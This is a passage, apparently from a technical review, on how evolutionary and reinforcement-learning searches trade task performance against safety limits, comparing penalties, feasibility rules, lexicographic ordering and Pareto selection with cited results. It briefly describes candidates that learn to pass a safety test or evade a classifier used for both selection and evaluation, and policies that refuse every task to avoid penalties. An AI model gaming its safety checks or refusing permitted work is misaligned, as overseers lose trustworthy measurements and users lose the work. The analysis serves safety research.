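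Adaptive penalties use feedback from the population instead of a timetable. Pošík (2022), in *Constraint Handling in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes two. The first, by Ben Hadj-Alouane and Bean, checks the best candidate from each of the last k rounds. It raises the penalty weight if all of them were infeasible, for example by a factor of 4, and lowers it if all were feasible, for example by a factor of 2.8. The second, called ASCHEA, aims for a set share of feasible candidates, typically about 60%. It multiplies the weight by about 1.1 when the share is at or below the target and divides by the same factor when the share is above it. Three of the six candidates are feasible, so the weight would rise. Starting from 1, it would take 22 rounds to pass 8, and the winner could be unsafe in all of them.

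With these rules, the user no longer has to guess the weight but must guess the window k, the factors and the target share instead. The rules also lower the weight whenever enough candidates pass, which is sensible for a mathematical problem because it sends part of the population back to explore the boundary. This is odd as a safety rule, though, because the weight would also fall if the population had merely learned to pass the test.

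A third adaptive rule, by Smith and Tate, deals directly with undiscovered gains. It multiplies the penalty by the gap between the best score overall and the best feasible score, which for the six candidates is 90 − 76 = 14. The developer sets a threshold for how close to feasible is close enough, and the penalty is 14 · (v/threshold)². With a threshold of 1 percentage point, B loses 56 points and C loses 3.5, so C beats D by half a point. With a threshold of 0.5, C loses 14 points and D wins. No candidate that exceeds the limit by more than the threshold can win, however large its gains, because the penalty grows with them. The rule's weakness is that when the best candidate overall is feasible, the gap is zero and violators go unpenalised.

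Ramirez and colleagues recommend a method from gradient-based training called a Lagrange multiplier, which raises the penalty weight in proportion to the current violation and lowers it when the limit is met with room to spare. They tested it on a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The multiplier hit it with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data, a problem that adapting the weight does not solve.

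### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao proposed doing without a penalty weight. They argued that in rank-based selection, a penalty only determines how often the task score decides a comparison and how often the violation does. Their algorithm, stochastic ranking, sets that balance directly through a probability P_f.

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Go down the list and compare each candidate with the next.
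3. If both are feasible, the one with the higher task score goes first.
4. If at least one is infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below P_f, the higher task score goes first. Otherwise the smaller violation goes first.
5. Repeat the pass until a whole pass changes nothing, or until there have been as many passes as candidates. Then keep the top of the list.

At P_f = 0.45, C ranks ahead of D in 45% of their direct comparisons. Some infeasible candidates therefore survive as bridges, but each is more likely to be eliminated than to survive.

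Runarsson and Yao tested stochastic ranking on 13 standard benchmark problems, with 30 runs of each. Each round produced 200 candidates and kept the best 30. At P_f = 0.45, the search found the known optimum in all 30 runs on six of the problems. They then replaced stochastic ranking with Joines and Houck's rising penalty and kept the rest of the search the same. Stochastic ranking did better on 10 of the 13 problems by every measure (best, median, mean and worst result) and tied on another. A steeper version of the rising penalty improved most of its results but beat stochastic ranking on only one problem.

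The best values of P_f lay between 0.4 and 0.5. At P_f = 0, the task score never decides a comparison that involves an infeasible candidate, much as in Kalyanmoy Deb's feasibility rules. That setting did worse than 0.45 on six problems, including one whose feasible region consists of many small separate spheres, and about as well on the other seven. Raising P_f from 0.45 to 0.475 improved most results, but on one problem the search found a feasible solution in only 6 of 30 runs.

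These benchmarks are short formulas whose constraints a computer can check exactly, so they don't test how the method handles noisy or incomplete safety tests. The method has since worked on neural networks. Hu and colleagues added stochastic ranking to their robot experiments, together with an adaptive multiplier for the learner. The combination was the only method to meet the torque limit on two of the five tasks, though no method met it on two others. Neither part did well alone. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used stochastic ranking to train a network that assigns deliveries to warehouse vehicles. The network kept delays within the limit on 100% of the training scenarios and 97% of the unseen ones, compared with 60% and 63% for a leading gradient-based constrained method. The two systems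 also differed in other ways, including how they chose training scenarios, so the gap can't be attributed to the ranking rule alone.

The method's drawback for safety is that it uses only the order of the violations and ignores their size. When compared directly with D, candidate A, at 9%, has the same 45% chance of being ranked first as C, at 2.5%. A developer who uses stochastic ranking to choose parents should still apply the limit strictly when choosing the final candidate.

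### When an average hides a catastrophe

All the rules so far use a single number for unsafe behaviour, usually an average over test cases. Suppose two coding agents each fail 10 of 1,000 cases. One leaves messy log files behind in all ten, while the other does so in nine and deletes a customer database in the tenth. Both have a violation rate of 1%, so a rule with a 2% limit penalises neither. Grading the harm from 0 to 100 and averaging the grades barely helps, because even a grade of 100 for the deleted database adds only 0.1 to the average.

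Averaging can also let safe behaviour offset unsafe behaviour. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In language-model training, a cost model often gives safe answers a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost. An answer at −10 and another at +5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average made it no safer. When they counted negative costs as zero, the number of unsafe answers fell. A fitness score can easily do the same with each test case's cost before averaging.

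A developer can give severe harm more influence by penalising the tail of the cost distribution. The standard measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates the difference between the mean and CVaR with a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is 100.

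They then measured the tail costs of policies trained with five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so checking the mean cost would have caught them. The exception was the CPO algorithm. On one task, its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its tail cost was 139.

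Penalising the tail cost did not reliably control it. On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints. As the penalties grew, task performance fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. On two tasks where robots had to run within a speed limit, a tail penalty brought the worst episodes within budget and kept performance high, but so did an ordinary penalty on the mean cost with a stricter budget. They argue that a penalty can control the tail only if the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Otherwise, a larger penalty mostly teaches the policy to stop doing the task.

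Researchers have applied tail measures to language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR to reduce toxic text, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the principle as optimising the average over the worst fraction of responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes that, instead of meeting a fixed threshold, the trained model should put less probability on highly harmful outcomes than a reference model does. In an evolutionary search, the parent could serve as the reference. A child would qualify only if, at every level of severity, it caused harm at least that severe no more often than its parent did, so it could not make up for one disaster with many small improvements.

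These methods were built for gradient-based training of single models, so they are indirect evidence about selection. The measures themselves transfer easily, but they need more test cases. The worst 1% of 1,000 cases is ten cases, so their average is much noisier than the mean of all 1,000, and the single worst case is noisier still. For a short list of outcomes that must never happen, it is simpler to reject any candidate that produces one, and to use a weighted penalty for minor faults. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction, with penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements.

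No penalty formula can penalise behaviour that never occurs in the test. If a candidate does something catastrophic once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 similar cases will miss it about 90% of the time, and neither the mean nor the tail of the results will reflect it.

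## Ranking safety ahead of performance

A penalty for unsafe behaviour determines how much extra task score can offset that behaviour, so an unsafe candidate can still be selected if its task score is high enough. A developer who does not want to set this trade-off can rank candidates by safety first and use the task score only to break ties. These ranking rules differ mainly in when they treat two candidates as equally safe.

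### Deb's feasibility rules

The best-known version is in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998). The algorithm holds tournaments in which it draws two candidates at a time, picks the winner using three rules, and copies it.

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher task score wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

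With a limit of 2%, these rules rank the six candidates D, E, F, C, B, A. No comparison combines the task score with the violation, so there is no weight to set.

Deb also writes the rules as a single fitness function. A feasible candidate keeps its task score, and an infeasible one gets the worst feasible score in the population minus its violation. The worst feasible score is F's 60, so C gets 59.5, B gets 58 and A gets 53. Candidate G, with a task score of 100 and a measured rate of 3.5%, beat D under a penalty weight of 10. Under Deb's rules G gets 58.5, and would get the same even with a task score of 1,000.

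The rules can also save work. Deb points out that an engineer would never calculate the cost of a design that breaks a constraint. Similarly, a developer can run the safety test first and skip the task evaluation for every candidate that fails, since the result would not affect any comparison.

Deb tried the rules on a small problem in which only about 0.7% of the search space was feasible. An older method, by Powell and Skolnick, also ranked feasible solutions first but kept a penalty weight for the infeasible ones. With that weight set to 1, it failed to find a feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs. With Deb's rules, all 50 runs found one, and 58% came within 1% of the optimum. After about 25 rounds, more than 90% of the population was feasible.

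When there are several limits, violations must again be weighted against each other, because the third rule needs a single number for the total violation. Deb divides each violation by its limit and adds the results. Suppose a coding agent may delete a file without permission in at most 0.1% of tasks and give a misleading summary in at most 5%. A candidate that deletes files in 0.2% of tasks then counts as being as bad as one that gives misleading summaries in 10%. The developer may not agree with that weighting, and should check it before the search starts.

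A more serious weakness is loss of variety. Deb saw this when he tested heavy penalties on the design of a welded beam. Once one solution became feasible, it had such an advantage that the population converged on it, and most penalty settings gave results more than 50% from the true optimum. His three rules give the first feasible candidate the same advantage, so he let two feasible candidates compete on task score only if they were similar. With this restriction and mutation, all 50 runs on a problem with 38 constraints beat the best previously published solution.

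*Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) reviews dozens of algorithms that use the rules. It attributes the rules' popularity to their simplicity and names premature convergence as their main drawback. To counter this, some of the algorithms add extra mutation, some replace the worst candidates with random ones, and some keep infeasible candidates that are close to the limit. In AI training, infeasible candidates kept this way would also pass on behaviors that had not been tested.

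### A limit that tightens during the search

The ε-constrained method, by Takahama and Sakai, allows violations up to a threshold ε, which starts large and shrinks during the search. Two candidates compete on task score if both violations are at most ε or if they are equal. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation wins. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello explain that an infinite ε removes the limit altogether, while ε = 0 ranks violation strictly ahead of performance, as Deb's rules do.

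Suppose ε starts at 7 percentage points and halves every round. If the six candidates stayed the same throughout, the winners would be as follows.

| Round | ε | Candidates within ε | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | all six | A |
| 2 | 3.5 | B, C, D, E, F | B |
| 3 | 1.75 | C, D, E, F | C |
| 4 | 0.88 | C, D, E, F | C |
| 5 | 0.44 | D, E, F | D |

A real population changes from round to round. If the developer keeps three parents, round 1 keeps A, B and C, so D's lineage is gone long before ε excludes its rivals. Rising penalties have the same problem. The ε method does limit how far a high task score can make up for poor safety, though. Once ε falls below 1.5, G cannot beat D, however high its task score.

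The method has a good record on mathematical problems. Combined with differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm, it had the best overall results in a 2006 competition with 24 test problems. That version repaired infeasible candidates by following the gradient of the constraints, and Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello note that later versions still needed this step to stay competitive. Safety tests rarely provide such a gradient, so the method may not perform as well with them.

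*ε-Constrained Differential Evolution Using an Adaptive ε-Level Control Method* reports that the usual exponential schedule for ε works poorly when the best solutions lie near the edge of the feasible region, and proposes adjusting ε during the search. This case is likely whenever safety reduces performance, because the highest-scoring feasible candidates will then be close to the limit. Another variant in the 2011 review applied the ε comparison to only 60% of the population and ranked the rest by performance alone. This improved benchmark results, but in a safety setting 40% of the population would evolve without regard for the limit.

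### Strict order and tolerance

Unlike Deb's rules and the ε method, lexicographic order does not need a permitted rate. It ranks candidates by the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties. With safety first, candidate x beats candidate y if ĝ(x) < ĝ(y), or if the two measured rates are equal and f(x) > f(y).

The strict version ranks the six candidates E, F, D, C, B, A. Choosing E over D lowers the task score by six points. If the test had 200 cases, E failed one and D failed three. Two candidates with the same true failure rate of 1% would differ by at least two failures in about 43% of such tests, so E may well be no safer than D.

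A larger test measures safety more precisely, but it also brings strict order closer to selecting on safety alone. E and F tie at 0.5% only because a test with 200 cases is coarse. With 10,000 cases, exact ties would be rare, so the task score would almost never affect selection.

The usual remedy is a tolerance, τ. The developer finds the lowest measured rate in the population, keeps every candidate within τ of it, and picks the one with the highest task score. The safest candidates are at 0.5%, so with τ at 1 percentage point the developer keeps D, E and F and picks D. With τ at 2 points, the developer also keeps C and picks it, with a measured rate of 2.5%. Because τ is measured from the lowest rate in the population, it does not by itself enforce the 2% limit.

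The selection step should measure the tolerance from the safest candidate, not between pairs. Suppose a tournament treats any two candidates within 1 point of each other as equally safe. C then beats D on task score, D beats E on task score, and E beats C on safety. Each candidate loses to one of the others, so the winner depends on which pair meets first.

The reference point can also become less safe over time. If D wins and both E and F leave the population, the safest measured rate becomes 1.5%, and a child of D at 2.5% is now within tolerance. Its own child could reach 3.5%. Each step is limited to one percentage point, but the total increase has no limit. The developer can prevent this by measuring from the safest candidate ever found, although that candidate's result may have been due to chance.

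D wins under both Deb's rules and a tolerance of 1 point, but the two rules would treat its offspring differently. Suppose a child of D scores 77 with a measured rate of exactly 2%. Deb's rules prefer the child to D and ignore the fact that E was four times safer on the test. Selection therefore draws the population towards the 2% limit, where a small error in the test hides a real violation. The tolerance rule excludes the child for as long as E or F remains in the population, because the child's measured rate is 1.5 points worse. A developer can also combine the two rules by rejecting everything above 2% and applying the tolerance to what is left.

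### Tests in random order

Lexicase selection also applies one criterion at a time, but it shuffles the criteria anew for each parent it chooses, so none always comes first. Researchers use it in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, and the criteria there are test cases. The algorithm keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first case, then only the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the cases run out. If the cases run out first, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

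If a developer shuffles the task score and the violation rate as two tests, safety gets no priority over performance. The task score comes first in half of all shuffles, so A becomes a parent in half of the draws.

Lexicase selection is more useful with individual safety cases. Suppose only one candidate in the population passes a certain case out of 200. That case comes first in about one shuffle out of 200, and the candidate then becomes a parent whatever its average score. Rules based on average scores could easily eliminate it, along with a safeguard that no other candidate has. Lexicase selection therefore helps keep rare safeguards in the population until crossover or further mutation can combine them.

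It can also let a dangerous candidate through. A candidate that passes 199 of 200 cases but deletes a database in the other may become a parent if that case comes late in the order. As with penalties, the developer can reject such candidates outright and shuffle only the remaining cases.

### Lexicographic order in machine learning

*Targeted Hyperparameter Optimization with Lexicographic Preferences Over Multiple Objectives*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, applies the idea to choosing training settings. Its algorithm, LexiFlow, keeps one current best configuration instead of a population. In the version printed in *HyperTime* (2023), a study of tuning for data that change over time, the algorithm tries a configuration a short distance away in a random direction. If that is not better in the lexicographic order, it tries the same distance in the opposite direction. If neither is better, it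 keeps its current configuration, and after enough failures it shortens the distance. It also restarts from time to time to escape configurations that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

The developer can give each objective a tolerance. LexiFlow sets its thresholds from the history of configurations it has visited, not just from the current one, which limits the sliding described above. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report strong results on several tuning tasks. *Refined Coreset Selection* (2023) adapted the algorithm to find a small subset of training data, ranking model performance first and subset size second. None of this work tests LexiFlow on a safety measure, but a developer could rank a violation rate first without changing the procedure.

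In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) directly tested ranking safety first. They trained agents to minimise a safety cost and, subject to that, to maximise reward. In one family of algorithms, the agent learns to estimate each action's long-run value separately for safety and reward. It then keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance of the best, and chooses among them by expected reward. A second family first improves the policy's safety, then improves its reward while allowing safety to fall by no more than a small tolerance. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit, and in practice both steps run at once, at different speeds.

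They also proved a limit on how much safety the agent can lose through the tolerance in the first family. If the agent may give up τ at every decision, its total long-run loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes count. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100τ, so a tolerance that looks negligible for one action may not be over a whole episode.

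The experiments, now four years old, compared both families with three methods that use a fixed limit on cost or on the risk of exceeding it. Each algorithm had ten runs in each of three simulated environments, and the results varied considerably.

| Environment | Safety cost | Result of safety-first training |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe zone | Fairly safe. The value-based agent earned about as much reward as agents trained without the cost; the others were more cautious and earned less |
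| GridNav: reach a goal on a grid | Entering unsafe squares | The value-based agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. The others matched most rivals on safety and earned the most reward |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | Collisions | About as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but more reward |

In GridNav, the environment sometimes pushed the agent in a random direction, so moving at all carried some risk. The value-based agent mostly stayed near the start, which is a legitimate solution when safety comes strictly first. It did so even though Skalse and colleagues had set the tolerance to 5% of the best available value, compared with 0.1% in CartSafe, so the tolerance may have to be generous for an agent to complete its task. When they varied the tolerance in CartSafe, performance changed only gradually, so the method did not depend on an exact value there.

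The driving result is more worrying. When the agents could not reduce collisions, they improved the second objective instead. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is the wrong way for a car to fail. Lexicographic ordering sets no minimum standard, so it always selects a winner. If D, E and F were missing from the population of six, it would select C, at 2.5%, without any sign that something was wrong, whereas a fixed limit would select none of the remaining candidates.

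A developer often doesn't know in advance what level of safety a task allows. A fixed limit may then be impossible to meet, or so loose that it accepts less safety than the system could have reached without losing performance. Skalse and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer their lexicographic approach. A developer can get the advantages of both methods by training in lexicographic order and then applying an absolute limit before anyone uses the result.

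More recent work has mostly developed the method for other purposes. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a lexicographic evolutionary algorithm to find counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would have altered a model's decision, such as a higher income on a rejected loan application. It argues that people find it much easier to rank objectives than to give them numerical weights. It also concedes that some sets of objectives seem to have no natural order, or only a partial one. This is likely when there are several kinds of harm. A developer may be sure that safety matters more than speed, but not whether preventing privacy breaches matters more than preventing biased answers. Freitas, in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, compares lexicographic ordering with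 Pareto fronts for decisions about loans, surgery and hiring, and argues for combining them.

Theorists have also studied ranking objectives by priority in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain results, much like choosing which candidates to test further. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) considers both how to lose little while learning and how to identify the best option at the end. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) compares filtering by priority with adding all the objectives into one score. With filtering, its bound on the learner's losses for the top objective no longer depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. In the most favourable case, filtering also reduces the bounds' dependence on the number of objectives from m to √m. These results are mathematical guarantees under stated assumptions, not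 measurements on AI systems, but they support deciding by priority when results are noisy.

The developer still chooses the tolerance. Fernandes and Medeiros, in *Determining the Tolerance Threshold*, instead use machine learning to set it and report better accuracy and efficiency. That makes sense when all the objectives measure performance. When the first objective is safety, the tolerance is how much extra unsafe behaviour the developer will accept for a better score, and an algorithm that tunes it for accuracy would set that amount without anyone noticing.

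### When the test itself is dangerous

All these rules use test results, so they cannot prevent harm caused by the tests themselves. A robot controller can injure someone on its first trial, and an agent with access to a real bank account can empty it. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms aim for a safe final policy and do not guarantee safety during learning.

One response is to change how the search makes new candidates so that fewer are dangerous. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) does this with a method called safety-oriented search. One agent trains with PPO, an ordinary gradient method, and stores the unsafe situations it gets into.

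1. It makes several mutated copies of the agent. For each weight in the network, it estimates how strongly that weight affects the agent's actions in the stored unsafe situations, and divides the random change by this sensitivity, up to a cap. Influential weights change little and others change more.
2. It runs the copies and keeps those with at least the agent's reward and at most its safety cost.
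3. It checks the survivors against a few written rules, such as "if there is a hazard close in front, turn or move backward", and estimates how often each one would break them.
4. The candidate with the fewest violations replaces the agent. If no copy does better, the agent continues unchanged.

The second step compares the copies with the current agent, so a higher reward cannot make up for a higher measured cost. The division in the first step comes from earlier work by Joel Lehman and others, who called a mutation "safe" if it did not destroy what the network had learned. Marchesini and colleagues base the division on unsafe situations, so that the copies try somewhat different actions there and otherwise behave much as before.

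In ten runs per task on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, the method earned about as much reward as plain PPO and reduced the safety cost to roughly the level of a PPO variant with a Lagrange multiplier. That variant kept to its cost limit most reliably, but its robots often stood still or drove in circles. The method depended on the information about unsafe situations. With ordinary random mutations, or with sensitivities calculated from arbitrary situations, it earned less reward than plain PPO and had a higher cost.

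The rule check in step 3 is an estimate from samples, because a formal check of the network would have added more than 48 hours to a training run of about two hours. The estimate was over 73 times faster, and with suitable settings its error was below 0.5%. The weakness of the rule check is that someone has to write the rules. Three rules covered almost 99% of the unsafe situations in these navigation tasks, but the researchers found it hard to write any for a robot with 12 joints. Even without the rules, the method did better than the alternatives.

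*Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini and Amato, 2022) later tested the mutations without the rule check on that 12-joint robot and a simulated wheeled one. On the 12-joint robot, the method matched the reward of two constrained methods with a much lower safety cost. The Lagrange variant stayed within its limit but never learned to walk.

In both studies the population ran in a simulator. The method needs one because its trials can be harmful, even though it produces a safer agent. It learns from unsafe situations that the agent has already been in, and it has to run every mutated copy to find out which are safer.

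Where there is no good simulator, the search can stay close to candidates that have already proved safe. Suppose the violation rate changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two candidates:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

If x has a known rate g(x) below the limit c, the developer can try any candidate within a distance of (c − g(x))/L from x without breaking the limit. If L is 1 percentage point per unit, the limit is 2%, and the measured rates are true, the search can move 0.5 units from D but 1.5 units from E. Deb's rules give no credit for E's extra safety, even though it lets the search explore three times as far.

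L can be hard to bound. An engineer may be able to do it for a controller with a few adjustable numbers. In a large neural network, however, a small change in the weights can switch a behaviour on or off, so a safe bound might allow almost no change to the weights. When a language model rewrites a program, there may be no useful measure of distance between the old and new versions, since deleting one line can remove the only check before a payment.

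In those cases the developer has to contain the test itself, using dummy accounts, copies of real systems and no outside access. A candidate should get access to real accounts or systems only after it has passed the harmless stages. Staged evaluation like AlphaEvolve's suits this well. But a candidate may behave differently with a dummy account than with a real one, which adds to the systematic error b.

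## Treating safety and performance as separate objectives

A penalty needs a weight before the search begins, and a lexicographic order needs a priority and usually a tolerance. Pareto selection postpones these choices. It keeps the task score and the violation rate as two separate numbers, and candidate x dominates candidate y if

f(x) ≥ f(y) and ĝ(x) ≤ ĝ(y), with at least one of the two strict.

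The Pareto front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Among the six, E dominates F, because both have a measured violation rate of 0.5% and E scores ten points more. In every other pair, the candidate with the higher score also has more violations, so neither dominates. The front therefore contains A, B, C, D and E, and A, with a violation rate of 9%, ranks equally with E, at 0.5%.

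### NSGA-II

Dominance doesn't rank candidates within a front, so practical algorithms add a tie-breaker to choose, for example, three parents from a front of five. The best known is NSGA-II, from *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). Each round goes as follows.

1. Merge the N parents with their N offspring.
2. Put every undominated candidate in the first front and set it aside. The candidates that are now undominated form the second front, and so on. This is non-dominated sorting.
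3. Fill the next population front by front, until a front no longer fits.
4. From that front, take the candidates with the largest crowding distance.

Crowding distance measures how isolated a candidate is within its front. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the range of that objective. The distance is the sum of these fractions. The candidates with the highest and lowest value on any objective get an infinite distance.

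For B, the neighbours are A and C, so its distance is (90 − 80)/20 + (9 − 2.5)/8.5 = 1.26. C gets 0.69 and D gets 0.74. A and E are at the ends, so they get infinity. A developer who keeps three candidates therefore keeps A, E and B, and drops D, which won under Deb's feasibility rules. The three kept candidates have an average measured rate of 4.5%, only slightly better than the 5.2% that resulted from ignoring safety.

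Selecting non-dominated candidates suits a developer who wants a wide range of options. But the candidate with the highest task score can't be dominated, however unsafe it is, unless a safer candidate matches its score. An agent that refuses every task scores no points but has no violations, so it can't be dominated either unless another candidate scores points without any violations.

### Adding a limit

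Deb and colleagues also proposed the usual fix, constrained domination, which changes only one of the three feasibility rules. When both candidates are feasible, x now beats y only if x dominates y, so a higher task score alone is not enough.

With a limit of 2%, D and E form the first front and F the second. C, B and A follow, each in its own front. The top three are now D, E and F, all feasible.

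Constrained domination also weakens the feasibility rules' pull towards the limit. D, E and D's child, which has 77 points and a rate of exactly 2%, all rank equally, so being safer than the limit requires still counts in the ranking.

With several limits, the developer still has to add up the violations, as under Deb's original rules. An earlier method by Fonseca and Fleming avoided this by ranking candidates equally if they broke different limits. Deb and colleagues objected that a candidate that barely breaks one limit would then rank equally with one that breaks another by a wide margin, and that the search might spend longer on infeasible candidates. Their objection is a good one for safety, because an agent that reveals slightly too much private data should not rank equally with one that regularly deletes files.

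### When the objectives multiply

A developer who worries about privacy breaches, deleted files and misleading summaries might make avoiding each one a separate objective, alongside accuracy and speed. Every added objective gives a poor candidate another chance to be best at something. For two random candidates and m unrelated objectives, the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−m), which is a half for two objectives and one in 16 for five. In a population of 32 such candidates, the first front contains about 4 on average with two objectives, 9 with three, 15 with four and 20 with five. The front is even larger when the objectives conflict.

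Once nearly all candidates are on the first front, the tie-breaker, crowding distance, decides most selections, and it rewards candidates for being unusual. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) explains why crowding distance also stops measuring isolation properly when there are three objectives. With two objectives, sorting a front by task score also sorts it by violation rate, so a candidate has the same neighbours on both, but with three, its neighbours on one objective can be far away on the others.

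Adding objectives can drastically increase NSGA-II's running time. With three or more objectives, it fails to solve one simple benchmark efficiently. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves that it needs at least exponential time on another benchmark with four or more objectives, even though most solutions there are dominated. The related algorithms NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA break ties differently and provably solve many of the classic benchmarks. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) instead fixes the crowding distance, which NSGA-II uses to break ties. These theorems concern artificial problems, but they suggest setting limits on most kinds of harm and keeping only two or three objectives.

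Small populations also make Pareto selection less effective. *MAGE* (2026) describes a search that evolves prompts for accuracy, length and a safety score. When each round produced three new prompts, their accuracy differed too little for Pareto selection to have much effect, but with five the Pareto front became informative.

### Multi-objective PBT

In *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023) extended PBT to several objectives. They trained populations of 32 networks for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Every two epochs, the algorithm sorted the population into fronts and replaced each network in the bottom quarter with an altered copy of a random one from the top quarter. It broke ties within a front by repeatedly picking the network farthest from those it had already ranked. This worked slightly better than crowding distance.

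They tested three pairs of objectives:

- precision (how many of a classifier's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the true positives it finds);
- accuracy and fairness, measured by the gap between the average predictions for men and women;
- accuracy and adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images that an attack has slightly altered.

They compared whole fronts by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every candidate. If the reference point is a score of 50 and a violation rate of 10%, the front from A to E covers 301 units. Removing A reduces the area by 6 units, and removing E reduces it by 20. If the reference rate is 20% instead, removing A reduces the area by 66 units and removing E still reduces it by 20, so the importance of A, the least safe candidate, depends on an arbitrary choice.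 The hypervolume can also grow without any candidate becoming safer, as it would if A's score rose from 90 to 100.

The table gives average validation hypervolumes, multiplied by 100. Higgs is a particle-physics dataset, CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and Adult contains census records.

| Task | Random search | PBT on one objective | Multi-objective PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall, Higgs | 36.88 | 38.14 (the better of the two) | 39.22 |
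| Accuracy and fairness, CelebA | 16.51 | 15.17 (fairness alone) | 16.76 |
| Accuracy and fairness, Adult | 3.64 | 2.80 (fairness alone) | 3.81 |

Multi-objective PBT beat random search on all nine tasks, by between 1.5% and 9%. It sometimes beat single-objective PBT by much more. On the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, PBT that selected for accuracy alone reached a hypervolume of 24.54, compared with 34.99 for multi-objective PBT, because its networks were not robust. PBT that selected for fairness alone did worse than random search and produced mostly inaccurate networks. Versions that combined the objectives into one score usually performed better than single-objective PBT but worse than multi-objective PBT.

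On CelebA, Dushatskiy and colleagues found many networks that gave the same answer for every photograph. Such a network treats men and women identically, so its fairness score is perfect and Pareto selection does not remove it. They tried constrained domination with a minimum accuracy just above that of a constant answer. This reduced the number of useless networks but barely changed the hypervolume, so they left it out of the main experiments. A developer who treats safety as an objective therefore needs to set a minimum performance as well as a limit on violations.

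### Adapters for a language model

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies NSGA-II directly to a language model's behavior. Each of its 32 candidates is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose own weights stay fixed. In each of the search's 50 rounds, all the adapters answer the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scores harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measure honesty. An archive also stores one adapter for each occupied cell of a 10 × 10 × 10 grid over the three scores, and supplies partners for crossover.

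The front shows a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which had a correlation of −0.67 across the archives. Adapters at one end scored above 0.85 on helpfulness but 0.76 on harmlessness, while those at the other end scored above 0.95 on harmlessness but 0.72 on helpfulness. Honesty was largely independent of both.

Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with other methods over 30 runs, giving each the same amount of computing. ORPO is a gradient-based method, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary one that used a weighted sum of the three scores. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method's accuracy exceeds 60%.

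| Method | Safe answers to 500 adversarial prompts | Score on RewardBench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, weighted sum | 88.8% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| ORPO | 89.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| EvoPref | 91.2% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| EvoPref, adapter chosen for safety | 93.8% | 74.8% | not reported |

The gain in coverage is much larger than the gain in safety, and it depends on using crowding distance to break ties. Without crowding distance, coverage fell to 70.0%. Llama Guard 3 judged harmlessness both during selection and in the final evaluation, so adapters that had come to produce harmful answers it fails to detect would look safe in both. HarmBench gives better evidence that the safety gain is real, because its attacks were not used in the search. On HarmBench, the safety-focused adapter gave 91.2% safe answers, compared with 86.4% for ORPO.

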